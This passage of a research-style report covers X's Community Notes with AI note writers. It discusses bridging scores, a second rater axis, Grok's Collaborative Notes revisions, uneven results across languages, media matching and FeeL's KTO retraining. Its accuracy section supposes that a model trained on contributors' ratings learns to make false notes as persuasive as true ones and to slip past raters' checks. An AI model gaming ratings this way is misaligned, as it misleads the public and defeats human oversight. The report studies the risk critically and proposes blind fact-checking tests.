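Contributors can also select reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they more often said the note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), and Li and Bakker found that their program sometimes mistook jokes, satire or opinions for factual claims. GPT-4o made similar mistakes in Goyal and colleagues' work on subreddits, where it underrated short jokes.

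The ratings advantage was largest for text-only posts, though it remained positive for posts with images or video. It nearly disappeared for posts about AI-generated content. The program had no tool for tracing images or detecting synthetic ones, and the only part of each video it received directly was a thumbnail, so better tools might change this result.

### More than one kind of disagreement

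X's formula places every rater on a single line. Suppose two left-leaning raters disagree about whether to trust health agencies, but both find a note about vaccines helpful. The formula treats them as being on the same side, even though they have agreed across a real divide.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by fitting the formula to 212.9 million public ratings. They gave each rater and note a second factor, so that $f_u f_n$ became $f_{u1}f_{n1} + f_{u2}f_{n2}$. They then checked how well versions with different numbers of axes predicted ratings left out of the fitting. This test used a smaller, later set of 55.7 million ratings.

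| Number of axes | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The first axis follows left–right politics. The second gives about a quarter as much improvement as the first, and the third adds very little. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it.

They also tested whether the second axis only reflected the subject of a note. They estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on those subjects. The second axis reduced the prediction error more than the first did, which is good evidence that a second viewpoint carries over from one topic to another.

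They also examined the fifth of notes that divide left and right least. Among those with at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the notes nearest the centre of the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. A note can therefore satisfy both political sides and still go unpublished because raters disagree along another axis.

Adding an axis to the formula would not get those notes published under the current rule, because their note intercepts are low in the two-axis version as well. Some may be less helpful. The second axis shows that people at one end of it support the note, and X would have to decide how to use that information. It could require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

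The label "trust in institutions" is also uncertain. Andreou and Sirivianos had no survey of what raters think of institutions, and part of the axis may reflect region or language. When they compared the second axis from the COVID and Ukraine test with the two axes from the full data, the match was equally weak for both. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a second viewpoint exists than that it represents trust in institutions. Some smaller languages also have too few raters for many notes to reach a decision.

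The narrow definition of agreement could also affect which subjects an AI writer covers if it learns from X's decisions. The Community Writer's post-selection model learns which posts end up with Helpful notes, so it may learn to avoid subjects that split people along the second axis. Those subjects would then get fewer AI notes as well as fewer Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues break down Helpful notes by topic but don't test for this effect.

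### Ratings and accuracy

Contributors' ratings are a reasonable guide to accuracy when the writer isn't trying to exploit the raters' mistakes. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the COVID vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. The study appeared in May 2024, more than a year before X allowed AI writers, so it doesn't show what happens once a model trains on the ratings.

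Suppose 10% of a program's notes are false, and contributors approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the false ones, leaving the rest undecided. Training then makes the false notes as convincing as the accurate ones without making the program more truthful.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 18.5% | 20% |
| Notes allowed per day | 410 | 500 |
| Share of Helpful notes that are false | 2.7% | 10% |
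| False notes that X shows per day | About 2 | 10 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, every measure X uses to reward the program improves while the number of false notes the public sees rises fivefold. Real contributors can open a note's links and mark the note as incorrect, but a program that learns which arguments and sources they accept also gets better at passing that check.

Most of the Community Writer's safeguards, including ClaimOpinion, the helpfulness filter and the deletion model, predict ratings, so they would miss the same errors that raters miss. The screenshot filter comes closest to a separate check on the evidence, but it applies only to posts with images or video. The requirement for working links confirms only that a page exists, not that it supports the note. Miller and colleagues report no separate test of whether their program's notes are true.

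The field test offers limited reassurance about accuracy. People who rated notes less than fully helpful marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% versus 22.6%). An independent rating service judged the AI notes' sources slightly more factual, but it covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. Contributors also can't flag errors they don't notice. Li and Bakker's models weren't trained on the ratings, so their results can't show whether such training makes notes more accurate or just more convincing.

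Some ratings are also dishonest. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful because it had refuted one of the channel's claims on X. The note had already become Helpful. It lost that status after about a day, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible. An organised group that reached an accurate AI note first might get the program to delete it, and the program could then learn from the deletion as if the note had been bad. The deletion model takes raters' viewpoints into account, which should give some protection if the group's members share a viewpoint.

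Li and colleagues suggested giving raters more help, such as having one AI attack a note and another defend it. That might expose false claims, but the raters would still need to judge which AI was right. SpaceXAI could measure the effect of training more directly, because on some posts the Community Writer submits one note from CN Grok and one from Grok 4.20. Fact-checkers could check both notes without knowing which model wrote each one or how contributors had rated it. If CN Grok's notes won more ratings but contained more errors, its training would have made it more persuasive but less accurate. The fact-checkers would also need to see a sample of the rejected drafts, because both notes in each pair have passed the filters.

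## Revising AI drafts from contributors' suggestions

Contributors can rate the Community Writer's notes and select reasons from a list, but they can't ask it to fix a sentence. On February 5, 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and write suggestions, and Grok revises it. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, describes the feature in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback".

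In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington examined the first three months of collaborative notes. Their data cover every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026, including 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They describe how suggestions change individual notes but don't mention retraining Grok, so the suggestions steer it through the prompt.

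### One note from request to lock

In this example, a post claims that a photograph of a flooded airport shows last week's storm. The photograph and comments are invented, but the steps follow De and colleagues' description.

1. A contributor requests a note. Only requests from top writers start a draft, which means people with a strong record of Helpful notes.
2. Grok looks at the post, the replies, any images or video and any existing notes. It drafts a note saying that the photograph dates from 2019, and cites a blog. Automatic checks reject drafts that contain spam, read oddly, aren't in English or score low on a language model's estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again up to ten times.
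3. Contributors rate the note. After five ratings, X's scoring program can apply the bridging formula. One contributor writes that the blog is unreliable and that the airport published the date itself. Another writes that the post doesn't need a note.
4. The system considers a revision. It checks whether the story has changed, whether to use the suggestions and whether the new text would differ enough from the old. It replaces a Not Helpful note fairly readily, but sets a very high bar for replacing a Helpful one unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. Grok cites the airport instead of the blog, and the system tells each contributor whether it used their suggestion.
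5. The revised text counts as a new note with its own identifier, and contributors have to rate it afresh. After two weeks without a change, the note's status locks.

The rating thresholds make it harder to revise drafts from contributors' suggestions. According to Miller and colleagues, a note can become Not Helpful after about five ratings, half as many as it needs to become Helpful. A draft can therefore become Not Helpful, and Grok can replace it, before it has enough ratings to become Helpful.

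### What contributors ask for

Two of the researchers read 100 suggestions and developed a set of categories, which GPT-5.5 then used to classify the whole collection. On a new sample of 100 suggestions, GPT-5.5's classifications agreed well with those of both researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 with one and 0.85 with the other).

| Type of suggestion | Typical content | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a claim | The full clip shows something else | 40.1% |
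| Comment on policy | The post doesn't need a note | 21.4% |
| Added context | Explain the difference between wealth and cash | 15.7% |
| Source critique | Wikipedia isn't a reliable source | 7.3% |
| Value judgment | Why are you defending this person? | 6.7% |
| Objection to AI | A bot shouldn't write notes | 4.8% |
| Wording or format | Put the sources on a new line | 4.1% |

Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing that anyone could check, and only about 13% included a link.

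De and colleagues measured which suggestions the system used by giving Grok 4.20 the old version, the new version and the suggestion, along with a prompt from X's own software. By this measure, the system at least partly adopted 37.7% of source critiques and 31.3% of suggestions about wording or format, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgments. It adopted specific suggestions more often than vague ones.

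These rates cover 7,004 of the 10,458 suggestions, presumably those that were followed by another version. The paper reports a human check of GPT-5.5's categories but not of Grok's decisions here. A match also doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the change. In the airport example, Grok might have found the airport's statement on its second search without the suggestion.

It seems right for a fact-checking system to ignore most value judgments. The objections to AI, and the many policy comments that say a post doesn't need a note, are a different problem, because a better draft won't satisfy someone who wants no AI or no note. Together these two categories make up about a quarter of all suggestions.

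The people rating these notes, whose feedback steers Grok, are also mostly experienced and politically divided. On average they had given 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes over the same period, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes. Their viewpoint factors clustered more at the two ends of X's scale.

### Do the revisions improve the notes?

De and colleagues ran the first phase of X's scoring program on the full public record to get a note intercept, or helpfulness score, for each version. Both the last version of a note and its best version scored significantly higher than the first. Notes that went through seven or more versions gained the most, though individual scores often fell as well as rose between versions.

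The best version's result is little evidence that revision helps, because the best of several versions can't score lower than the first. Comparing the first version with the last is fairer, but the rule for replacing notes also biases this comparison towards improvement. Suppose revision doesn't affect quality, every version is equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.3, and the system revises only notes that score 0.1. Every revised note then starts at 0.1 and its second version averages 0.2, so scores rise on average although the notes are no better.

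The researchers then looked at which suggestions went with larger gains, using a linear regression:

$$s_{t+1} - s_t = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k z_{k,t} + \gamma s_t + \delta m_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The score of version $t$ is $s_t$, so the left side is the change in score from one version to the next. The indicator $z_{k,t}$ is 1 if the new version used a suggestion with feature $k$, such as a challenge to a claim, and 0 otherwise. The number of suggestions is $m_t$, and the error term $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_k$ estimates how much more the score rose when the system used that kind of suggestion than when it didn't, for revisions that were alike in the other respects.

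Challenges to a claim (+0.085), comments on policy (+0.086) and changes to wording or format (+0.081) were associated with significantly larger gains. For comparison, X's basic threshold for showing a note is 0.40. Source critiques and added context had positive coefficients that were not statistically significant. The system adopts source critiques most readily, but there is no clear evidence that they raise the score. The figure for policy comments covers only those that Grok found some way to use, which may be quite different from comments such as "Note not needed".

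A second regression used the characteristics of the people who made the suggestions. Gains were larger when at least one of them was a prolific rater (+0.037) and smaller when at least one had an extreme viewpoint factor (−0.034).

The coefficient on the starting score, $\gamma$, was −0.67. If one version scores 0.2 more than another, the regression predicts that the next versions will differ by only about 0.07. De and colleagues explain that weaker notes have more room to improve, which is probably part of the reason. Random error in the scores would also make $\gamma$ negative, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. If scores were entirely random, $\gamma$ would be −1.

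De and colleagues conclude that human feedback leads to more helpful notes, but the regression can't establish that. All 285 transitions it covers used at least one suggestion, so it compares different kinds of adopted suggestions and never compares adopting a suggestion with ignoring it. Those 285 are only about 3% of the roughly 8,500 revisions in the data, because the researchers needed a score for both versions.

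The score could also rise for other reasons. If an official statement settles a disputed fact, contributors will challenge the old claim, but Grok will have a better source even without their suggestions. A contributor who learns that Grok used her suggestion may also rate the new version more generously, and with so few ratings, one person can noticeably change the score. To measure the effect of suggestions, X could have Grok write two revisions, one with the suggestions and one without, and randomly assign raters to them.

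In the week of the launch, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, quoted Coleman as saying that suggestions had already improved the accuracy and neutrality of notes. De and colleagues measured how helpful people found the notes and how long they took to reach a decision, but not whether the notes were accurate or neutral.

### Why so few of the notes appear

Whatever the revisions add, most of these notes never reach the public.

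| | Collaborative notes | Other AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Mean number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |

The figures for other notes are plausible. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026 and gives 18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human ones.

One possible explanation is how the notes were counted. If a note succeeds on its fourth version, a count of every version also includes the three that failed. De and colleagues don't say whether the 1.8% counts every version or only the best one for each post. Even if it counts every version, the roughly 345 that became Helpful were on at most 345 posts, or 3.3% of the total, which is still well below the 9.0% for human notes.

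The shortage of ratings is a better explanation. The table counts each person once across all versions of a collaborative note, so at least half of the notes had five raters or fewer in total and could not easily reach the ten ratings that a single version needs. Even a note with 15 raters may fall short if they are spread over three versions.

The shortage may be worse than it looks in the table, because the average of 25.7 raters per post probably leaves out posts that nobody rated. Averaging 25.7 raters across all 10,600 posts would require over 272,000 ratings, more than the entire collection contains.

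A note may also get few ratings because it is poor, since contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful. De and colleagues suggest two other reasons, that some contributors dislike AI notes and that others may feel they are expected to write a suggestion. Collaborative notes have lower average scores, but they aren't necessarily worse, because X's formula pulls scores towards zero when ratings are scarce. Comparing notes with similar numbers of ratings would be more informative.

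The posts also differ. Of those with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no ordinary human or AI note proposed. Top writers could have written notes on these posts but asked Grok for a draft instead, perhaps because the claims were hard to check or the posts seemed too obscure to be worth the effort. Collaborative notes did worse in every topic the researchers examined, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the gap, but posts on the same topic can still vary in difficulty and audience. Comparing notes on the about 2,500 posts that have both a collaborative note and another kind would remove most of this problem, but not differences in when the notes appeared.

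De and colleagues argue that collaborative notes mostly supplement other kinds of notes. Among posts on which X showed a collaborative note, 65.9% had no other Helpful note, though here too the AI note may have discouraged people from writing their own. Collaborative notes that reach a decision take longer to reach one than other notes, counting from the first version, and by then many people may have seen the post without a correction.

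### A different audience for each version

When a score rises from one version to the next, the text may have improved or different people may have rated it. Among notes with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. The share fell to 30.5% by the third version and 21.7% by the fifth.

Suppose ten people rate each of two versions on X's scale from 0 to 1, and four of them rate both.

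| Who rated | People | Average for version 1 | Average for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Version 1 only | 6 | 0.25 | |
| Version 2 only | 6 | | 0.75 |
| All raters of that version | 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The overall average rises by 0.20, even though the people who saw both versions rated the revision 0.25 lower on average. The rise comes entirely from replacing six critics with six more lenient raters.

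X's formula would correct for some of this by adjusting for each rater's general harshness and viewpoint, but it can't fully correct for a dislike of only some notes. If the six critics objected to AI authorship but rated human notes normally, the formula would attribute much of their disapproval to faults in the first version. Disagreement along a second axis, such as the one Andreou and Sirivianos found, could have the same effect.

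De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward instead of starting again, using repeat raters as anchors. The change in the repeat raters' scores would indicate how everyone else would probably respond to the new version. In the example, the four repeat raters lowered their scores by 0.25 on average. Applying the same drop to the six people who left lowers their average from 0.25 to 0, which gives an estimated average of 0.41 across all 16 people for the second version. Working backwards in the same way gives 0.66 for the first. The estimates now correctly show a fall between versions, and they use 16 people's opinions instead of ten, which would also ease the shortage of ratings.

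This assumes that people who left would have changed their minds in the same way as those who stayed. A contributor who hears that Grok used her suggestion has reason to return and to be pleased, so repeat raters may be too favourable. De and colleagues recommend notifying people who rated earlier versions. If X invited a random sample of them and most accepted, the anchors would be more representative.

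Li and Bakker similarly compared AI and human notes using people who had rated both. These raters resembled the others in their politics and in how often they found notes helpful, but restricting the comparison to them left only about 13% of the ratings. Li and Bakker also warn that someone who has read one note may use what they learned from it to judge the next. Someone who rates a first draft and then its revision likewise remembers the first draft, whereas most readers on X would see only the final version.

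Anchoring would work better for judging the whole system than for judging a single note. If five people rate the first version of a note and 40.9% return, about two would rate both versions. If people's changes in rating have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average change for two raters has a margin of error of about 0.55, which is larger than X's threshold for showing a note. With 1,000 repeat raters across many notes, the margin falls to about 0.02. De and colleagues propose the method but don't report a test of it. X's public data already identify who rated each version, so researchers could check whether repeat raters prefer the revisions.

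## Community Notes in smaller languages and on images and video

Collaborative notes fall short partly because too few people rate them, and ordinary notes in many languages have the same problem. Images and video raise a different problem, because X can copy a note about a picture onto posts that the note's raters never saw.

### Notes in 79 languages

According to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), X's public data doesn't record a note's language, so researchers have to detect it. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, ran a language-identification program on 671,358 notes written from September 2024, when the system became available worldwide, to June 2025. They found 79 languages. English accounted for 413,950 notes, or 62%, and the five most common languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and French) together made up over 90%.

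| Language | Notes | Became Helpful | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 413,950 | 7.8% | 88.1% |
| Japanese | 58,776 | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Turkish | 14,621 | 16.5% | 80.5% |
| Polish | 5,523 | 5.8% | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 2,269 | 7.3% | 91.3% |
| Serbian | 1,818 | 24.3% | 74.8% |

Among the 15 languages with more than 1,000 notes, Serbian has one of the smallest totals but the highest share of Helpful notes. A small language can therefore do well by this measure, but a high share could also mean that X's formula doesn't capture what Serbian raters disagree about, since most of the ratings it uses come from larger languages.

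The most striking gap is in Indian languages. India is among the countries that post most on X, but Stewart and colleagues found fewer than 700 notes in its languages, including 391 in Hindi and 96 in Tamil. X had added India to Community Notes only in April 2024, and many Indians may write their notes in English. But time and activity don't explain all the differences between languages. Germany and Italy joined in the same month as each other and produce similar numbers of posts, but there were 14,891 notes in German and 3,224 in Italian.

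Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no Helpful notes. Stewart and colleagues conclude that X's special scoring models for smaller communities stop working below roughly 100 notes. The small number of notes explains part of this pattern. In languages with 100 to 999 notes, about 7.3% of notes became Helpful. At that rate, a language with ten notes would have a 47% chance of having none rated Helpful, and 34 of the 48 languages had ten or fewer. But at least eight of the other 14, which had 11 to 99 notes, also had no Helpful notes, which is harder to attribute to chance.

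Seventeen of the 48 languages had at least one note that became Not Helpful, and six had at least one that became Helpful. A shortage of ratings could cause this difference, because a note needs fewer ratings to become Not Helpful than to become Helpful.

The count of 79 languages is uncertain. It includes one note in Ido, an invented language. When the researchers accepted only confident language identifications, the number of languages with a single note fell from 15 to five, but the ranking of the largest languages hardly changed.

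Writers also need sources that readers can understand, because a rater who can't read the source has less basis for judging the note. Notes that cited a certified fact-checking organisation became Helpful 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.1% for other notes. But 24 languages each have only one certified organisation that publishes mainly in that language. Of the non-English notes that cited a certified organisation, 30.6% linked to at least one that publishes mainly in a language other than the note's.

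### Too few raters or a biased rule?

X may publish fewer notes in a language because they don't collect enough ratings, or because its rule is harder on them even when they do. In their September 2026 analysis, Andreou and Sirivianos tried to separate these explanations. They sorted notes into bands by number of ratings and found the share that X published in each band. They then calculated the rate a language would have if its notes were spread across the bands in the same way as notes worldwide:

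$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all notes worldwide that fall in band $k$, and $p_k$ is the share of the language's notes in band $k$ that X published. The publication rates in the example below are invented, but the shares of notes with under 20 ratings are real (33% for all notes and 51% for Greek).

| | Notes with under 20 ratings | Published, under 20 ratings | Published, 20 or more | Overall rate | Adjusted rate |
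|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 33% | 2% | 15% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Language A | 51% | 2% | 15% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| Language B | 33% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Both languages have the same overall publication rate. Language A has too few ratings, and its disadvantage disappears after the adjustment. Language B has as many ratings as other languages, but X publishes a smaller share of its notes in both bands, so the adjustment doesn't reduce its disadvantage.

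The real results come from 2.3 million notes in X's data for June 14, 2026:

| Language group | Published | Adjusted for number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |

Greek looks like language A. Its notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide, and its adjusted rate is statistically indistinguishable from the global one. Of the ten language groups tested, only Hindi stayed below the global rate. Hindi's sample of 2,540 notes is not much larger than Greek's 1,921, so the margin of error on its adjusted rate may be similar to Greek's, which is about 1.8 percentage points. If so, Hindi's gap of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

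Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that small languages mainly lack raters. This is the most likely explanation for Greek, but X published Greek notes at a lower rate than notes worldwide in every band below 100 ratings, and at a higher rate in the bands above. Between 100 and 499 ratings, it published 30.7% of Greek notes and 17.7% of all notes, though only 254 Greek notes were in that band. The adjusted average gives more weight to notes with many ratings, which are more common worldwide than in Greek, so it could hide a disadvantage for the many Greek notes with few ratings.

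Publication also affects the number of ratings, because more people can rate a note once X shows it to everyone. If few unpublished Greek notes reach 100 ratings, most Greek notes with that many will be ones X has already published, which would make the adjusted rate too high. Comparing notes at the same early stage, such as when each received its twentieth rating, would avoid most of this problem.

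Differences in subject matter could hide a bias too. X published 27.2% of notes about scams but 6.7% of those about immigration, so a language with many scam notes could have a high publication rate even if the rule for publishing notes put it at a disadvantage. Andreou and Sirivianos couldn't adjust for this properly because they identified subjects mostly from English keywords. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a language community's size from the effects of its mix of topics or the make-up of its raters.

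Their language groups are also approximate. They assigned a note to a language if the note contained any matching character, so an English note that quotes one Greek word counts as Greek. Spanish notes mostly fell into the Portuguese group because the two languages share accented vowels. The Hindi group includes any note with Devanagari characters, which Marathi also uses, and misses Hindi written in Latin letters.

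The analysis leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and can't count notes that were never written, so the adjusted rate describes only what happens to notes that have already attracted some attention. A rule can treat those notes equally and still leave a small community with very few published notes. Greek had just 149 in the whole dataset.

X has scoring models for particular groups of users, intended partly to help non-English-speaking communities, but none of them decided any of those 149 notes. Greek notes also divide raters less than average along the left–right line and more than average along the second line of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found. This pattern held in every band, so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain it. The formula may be measuring Greek disagreements on a scale that suits other countries better.

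Lowering the number of ratings a note needs would get more notes published, but Andreou and Sirivianos advise against it because a small pool of raters is the easiest for an organised group to take over. They recommend recruiting more raters in each language and considering machine translation, so that people elsewhere could rate the notes. Translation would bring in more ratings, though perhaps from people who don't know the local politics. Recruitment also has limits. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has advised on taking Meta's version of community notes outside the United States. It says that such programmes depend on an active contributor base and have done best where civil society is strong.

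### AI writers outside English

AI writers could write more notes in small languages, but they can't supply the missing ratings. X has opened its interface for AI writers to posts in all languages. Miller and colleagues instruct CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two models, to match the language of the post.

Other parts of that program may work less well outside English. The model that selects posts encodes them with all-mpnet-base-v2, and ClaimOpinion, which scores drafts, is a fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa. Both were originally English models. Fine-tuning on notes in other languages may have helped ClaimOpinion, but Miller and colleagues don't report results by language.

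The post-selection model also uses a post's language. If Greek notes rarely become Helpful because few people rate them, the model may learn to skip Greek posts. The AI writer would then propose fewer Greek notes, leaving less feedback for later training. X could check for this by sending the writer a random sample of the posts that the model rejected in each language.

Collaborative Notes, as De and colleagues described it in June 2026, has a stricter limit, because automatic checks reject any draft that isn't in English. A Greek contributor can still ask for a note on a Greek post or suggest a change, but Grok can't publish the result in Greek. Grok could presumably answer the post in English, since the check applies to the draft and not the post, but that wouldn't help readers who don't know English. The instructions for classifying suggestions mention requests to write in a certain language,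 so some contributors may have objected.

It isn't clear whether X has removed the check since then. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues still called Collaborative Notes a pilot and didn't mention its language rules.

### Copying a note to matching images and videos

Posts that reuse a picture often contain nearly the same file, whereas written posts that make the same false claim may word it differently. X introduced notes on images in 2023. According to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, experienced writers could mark a note as about the image, and the note would then appear on every post that X's system identified as containing that image. SlashGear's *Twitter's Community Notes Are Getting A Massive Video Expansion* (2023) quotes a similar announcement for videos, which described the feature as a way to add context at scale to edited clips and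 AI-generated videos.

The announcements don't explain how the matching works, but X told users that it was meant to "err on the side of precision" and would miss some images that looked like matches. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real copies that the system finds. Suppose an old photograph appears in 100 posts. A strict system might find 60 of them with no mistakes, giving it a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. A looser one might find 90 but also put the note on 30 unrelated posts, which would lower precision to 75% and raise recall to 90%.

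A note can be out of place on a post even when the image matches perfectly. For example, one post may present a 2019 photograph of a flooded airport as last week's storm, while another correctly dates it to 2019. A note that gives the photograph's date is accurate on both posts, though unnecessary on the second. A note that says "the airport did not flood last week" makes no sense on the second post. Contributors judged the note while looking at the first post, and the matching system applies their judgement to posts with different captions.

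On Meta's platforms, by contrast, contributors must also agree that a note belongs on identical or nearly identical posts before Meta adds it to them, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. This guards against irrelevant notes but adds work for raters, who are already scarce in small languages.

Matching could also help those languages, because a note that English-speaking raters approved could appear on a Greek post with the same photograph without any Greek raters. Greek readers would still need a translation, and the Greek caption might make a claim that the note doesn't address.

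The available evidence on how well matching works is old. ProPublica examined 2,000 posts that spread 200 debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas conflict. Fewer than 60% of the claims had a note on any post, and only about 20% of the posts had one. Some claims were in text, which image matching can't help with, but ProPublica also found debunked images and videos that had a note on one post and none on another. X announced an improvement to its matching partway through the period ProPublica examined, so these results don't show how well the current system works.

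### What AI writers can check in a picture

X's AI writer can retrieve images and videos from posts and search the web for their origin. Its drafts on posts with media must also pass the screenshot filter. If a draft fails the first check, Miller and colleagues run the filter three more times, and the draft must pass all three. If $p$ is the chance of passing one check and the checks are independent, the overall chance of passing is

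$$p + (1-p)\,p^3$$

The extra checks would raise a good draft's chance of getting through from 80% with a single check to 90%, while a poor draft's chance would rise only from 20% to 20.6%. In practice, the filter may make the same mistake every time, which would reduce the benefit.

The filter receives still frames from a video. These can show that a clip matches older footage, but they can miss a short edit, and they can't reveal a cloned voice because they contain no sound. The writing models have access to the video itself, but Miller and colleagues don't say whether the models process its sound.

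Contributors can sometimes fill these gaps. In one suggestion that De and colleagues quote, a contributor traces a video to October 2024, not 2026, and names the person who made the original. In another, a contributor objects that none of the note's sources show the picture in the post, and that a table in the picture isn't enough to date it. Both comments give Grok something specific to look for or correct.

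X's quickstart guide for outside developers covers media only briefly. An AI writer must submit a short text with a source and can label the post as containing manipulated media. The guide doesn't list a way to mark a note as being about the image or video itself, so it is unclear whether an AI note can also appear on other posts with matching media. The guide still requires every request to run in test mode, which suggests that it is out of date.

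### How raters respond to notes on media

There is little evidence on how raters respond to notes on images and video, and most of it is indirect. Li and Bakker compare AI notes with human ones on posts with images or video, so their results don't show whether raters find notes on media more or less helpful than notes on text.

In Andreou and Sirivianos's topic counts, X published 21.7% of the notes that matched keywords such as "AI" and "deepfake", about twice the rate for all notes. Many of these notes probably say that a picture or video is artificial, and people on opposite political sides may agree on that more easily than on immigration. But the keywords also match notes about AI companies and miss notes that date an old photograph without mentioning AI, so the 21.7% figure doesn't measure how often X publishes notes on images and video in general.

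Miller and colleagues don't separate their results by media type either. To compare media notes with text notes fairly, researchers would need to match them by topic, language and number of ratings. They would also need to test the copied notes, because a note approved on the original post may not fit other posts. X could show contributors a random sample of matching posts, with their new captions, and ask whether the note belongs on each one.

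## Retraining on users' ratings

Grok revises a collaborative note when contributors suggest changes, but this doesn't change Grok's weights. Ratings have a more lasting effect if developers use them to retrain the model. Two projects tried this with chatbots in spring 2025. FeeL, an open project for speakers of many languages, planned to retrain its model continuously but has released no model since its launch. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days.

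### FeeL's interface and languages

FeeL (short for "Feedback Loop") was meant to let speakers of languages such as Dutch, Korean and Hebrew improve an open model by using it. The launch announcement, FeeL (2025), argues that companies control how closed models develop, while open models are often released once and never changed. It names MIT, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models and datasets), IBM, Cohere, KAIST and BIU as partners.

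A visitor chose a language, chatted with the model and could react to each answer in four ways:

| What the visitor did | What the app recorded |
|---|---|
| Gave a thumbs-up | The answer was good |
| Gave a thumbs-down | The answer was bad |
| Asked for another answer | The first answer was bad |
| Rewrote the answer | The rewrite was preferred to the original |

Rewrites are especially useful in a language the model writes badly, because they show what a natural sentence looks like. Counting a request for another answer as a thumbs-down is more doubtful, since some people are only curious what else the model might write.

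Meta's BlenderBot 3 had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a public website since August 2022, before the announcement that called FeeL the first of its kind. People could also give a reason for a thumbs-down, and Meta released the data, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). BlenderBot 3 was only open to adults in the United States, though, so FeeL's range of languages was new.

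FeeL gave each language its own standing instruction, such as to reply in fluent, natural English whatever language the user wrote in. It also stored the language's name with every conversation, so developers could train on one language at a time or put the name in the prompt, as Kumar and colleagues did with subreddit names. The team didn't specify in its announcement whether it intended to train one model per language or one for all of them.

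Speakers of the same language can belong to different communities. Arabic speakers in Morocco and Iraq, for example, may want different things from a model, but a single Arabic label would pool their ratings. Visitors could add a language by typing a name and an instruction, so they could have created separate entries for Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic.

### Training on single ratings

DPO needs preference pairs, but someone who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer. FeeL's developers turned to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as davanstrien explains in a Hugging Face post. Their KTO training scripts are in feel-fl's *open-human-feedback-chat*, an early version of the project's code. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* credits the method to Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, who based it on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research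 into how people weigh gains and losses.

For one rated answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho(y) - z)\big)\big] & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_{-}\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z - \log \rho(y))\big)\big] & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

The symbols $\rho(y)$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in DPO. The number $z$ estimates how far the model has moved from its frozen copy on average. Relative to that average, training makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Developers can use the weights $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ to correct an imbalance between the two ratings. If thumbs-ups outnumber thumbs-downs nine to one, for example, a thumbs-down can count nine times as much.

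This solves the problem of missing pairs but makes each rating harder to interpret. In a pair, both answers respond to the same question. A single thumbs-down may mean that the answer was bad, the question was hard or the user is strict, and the formula treats all three alike.

### What FeeL planned and what it released

The announcement promised to improve the model "in real time". The project's own description, Feel, likewise promised that feedback would flow automatically into training and continuously improve vision-language models. The public record shows much less:

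| Item on FeeL's Hugging Face page in May 2026 | Status |
|---|---|
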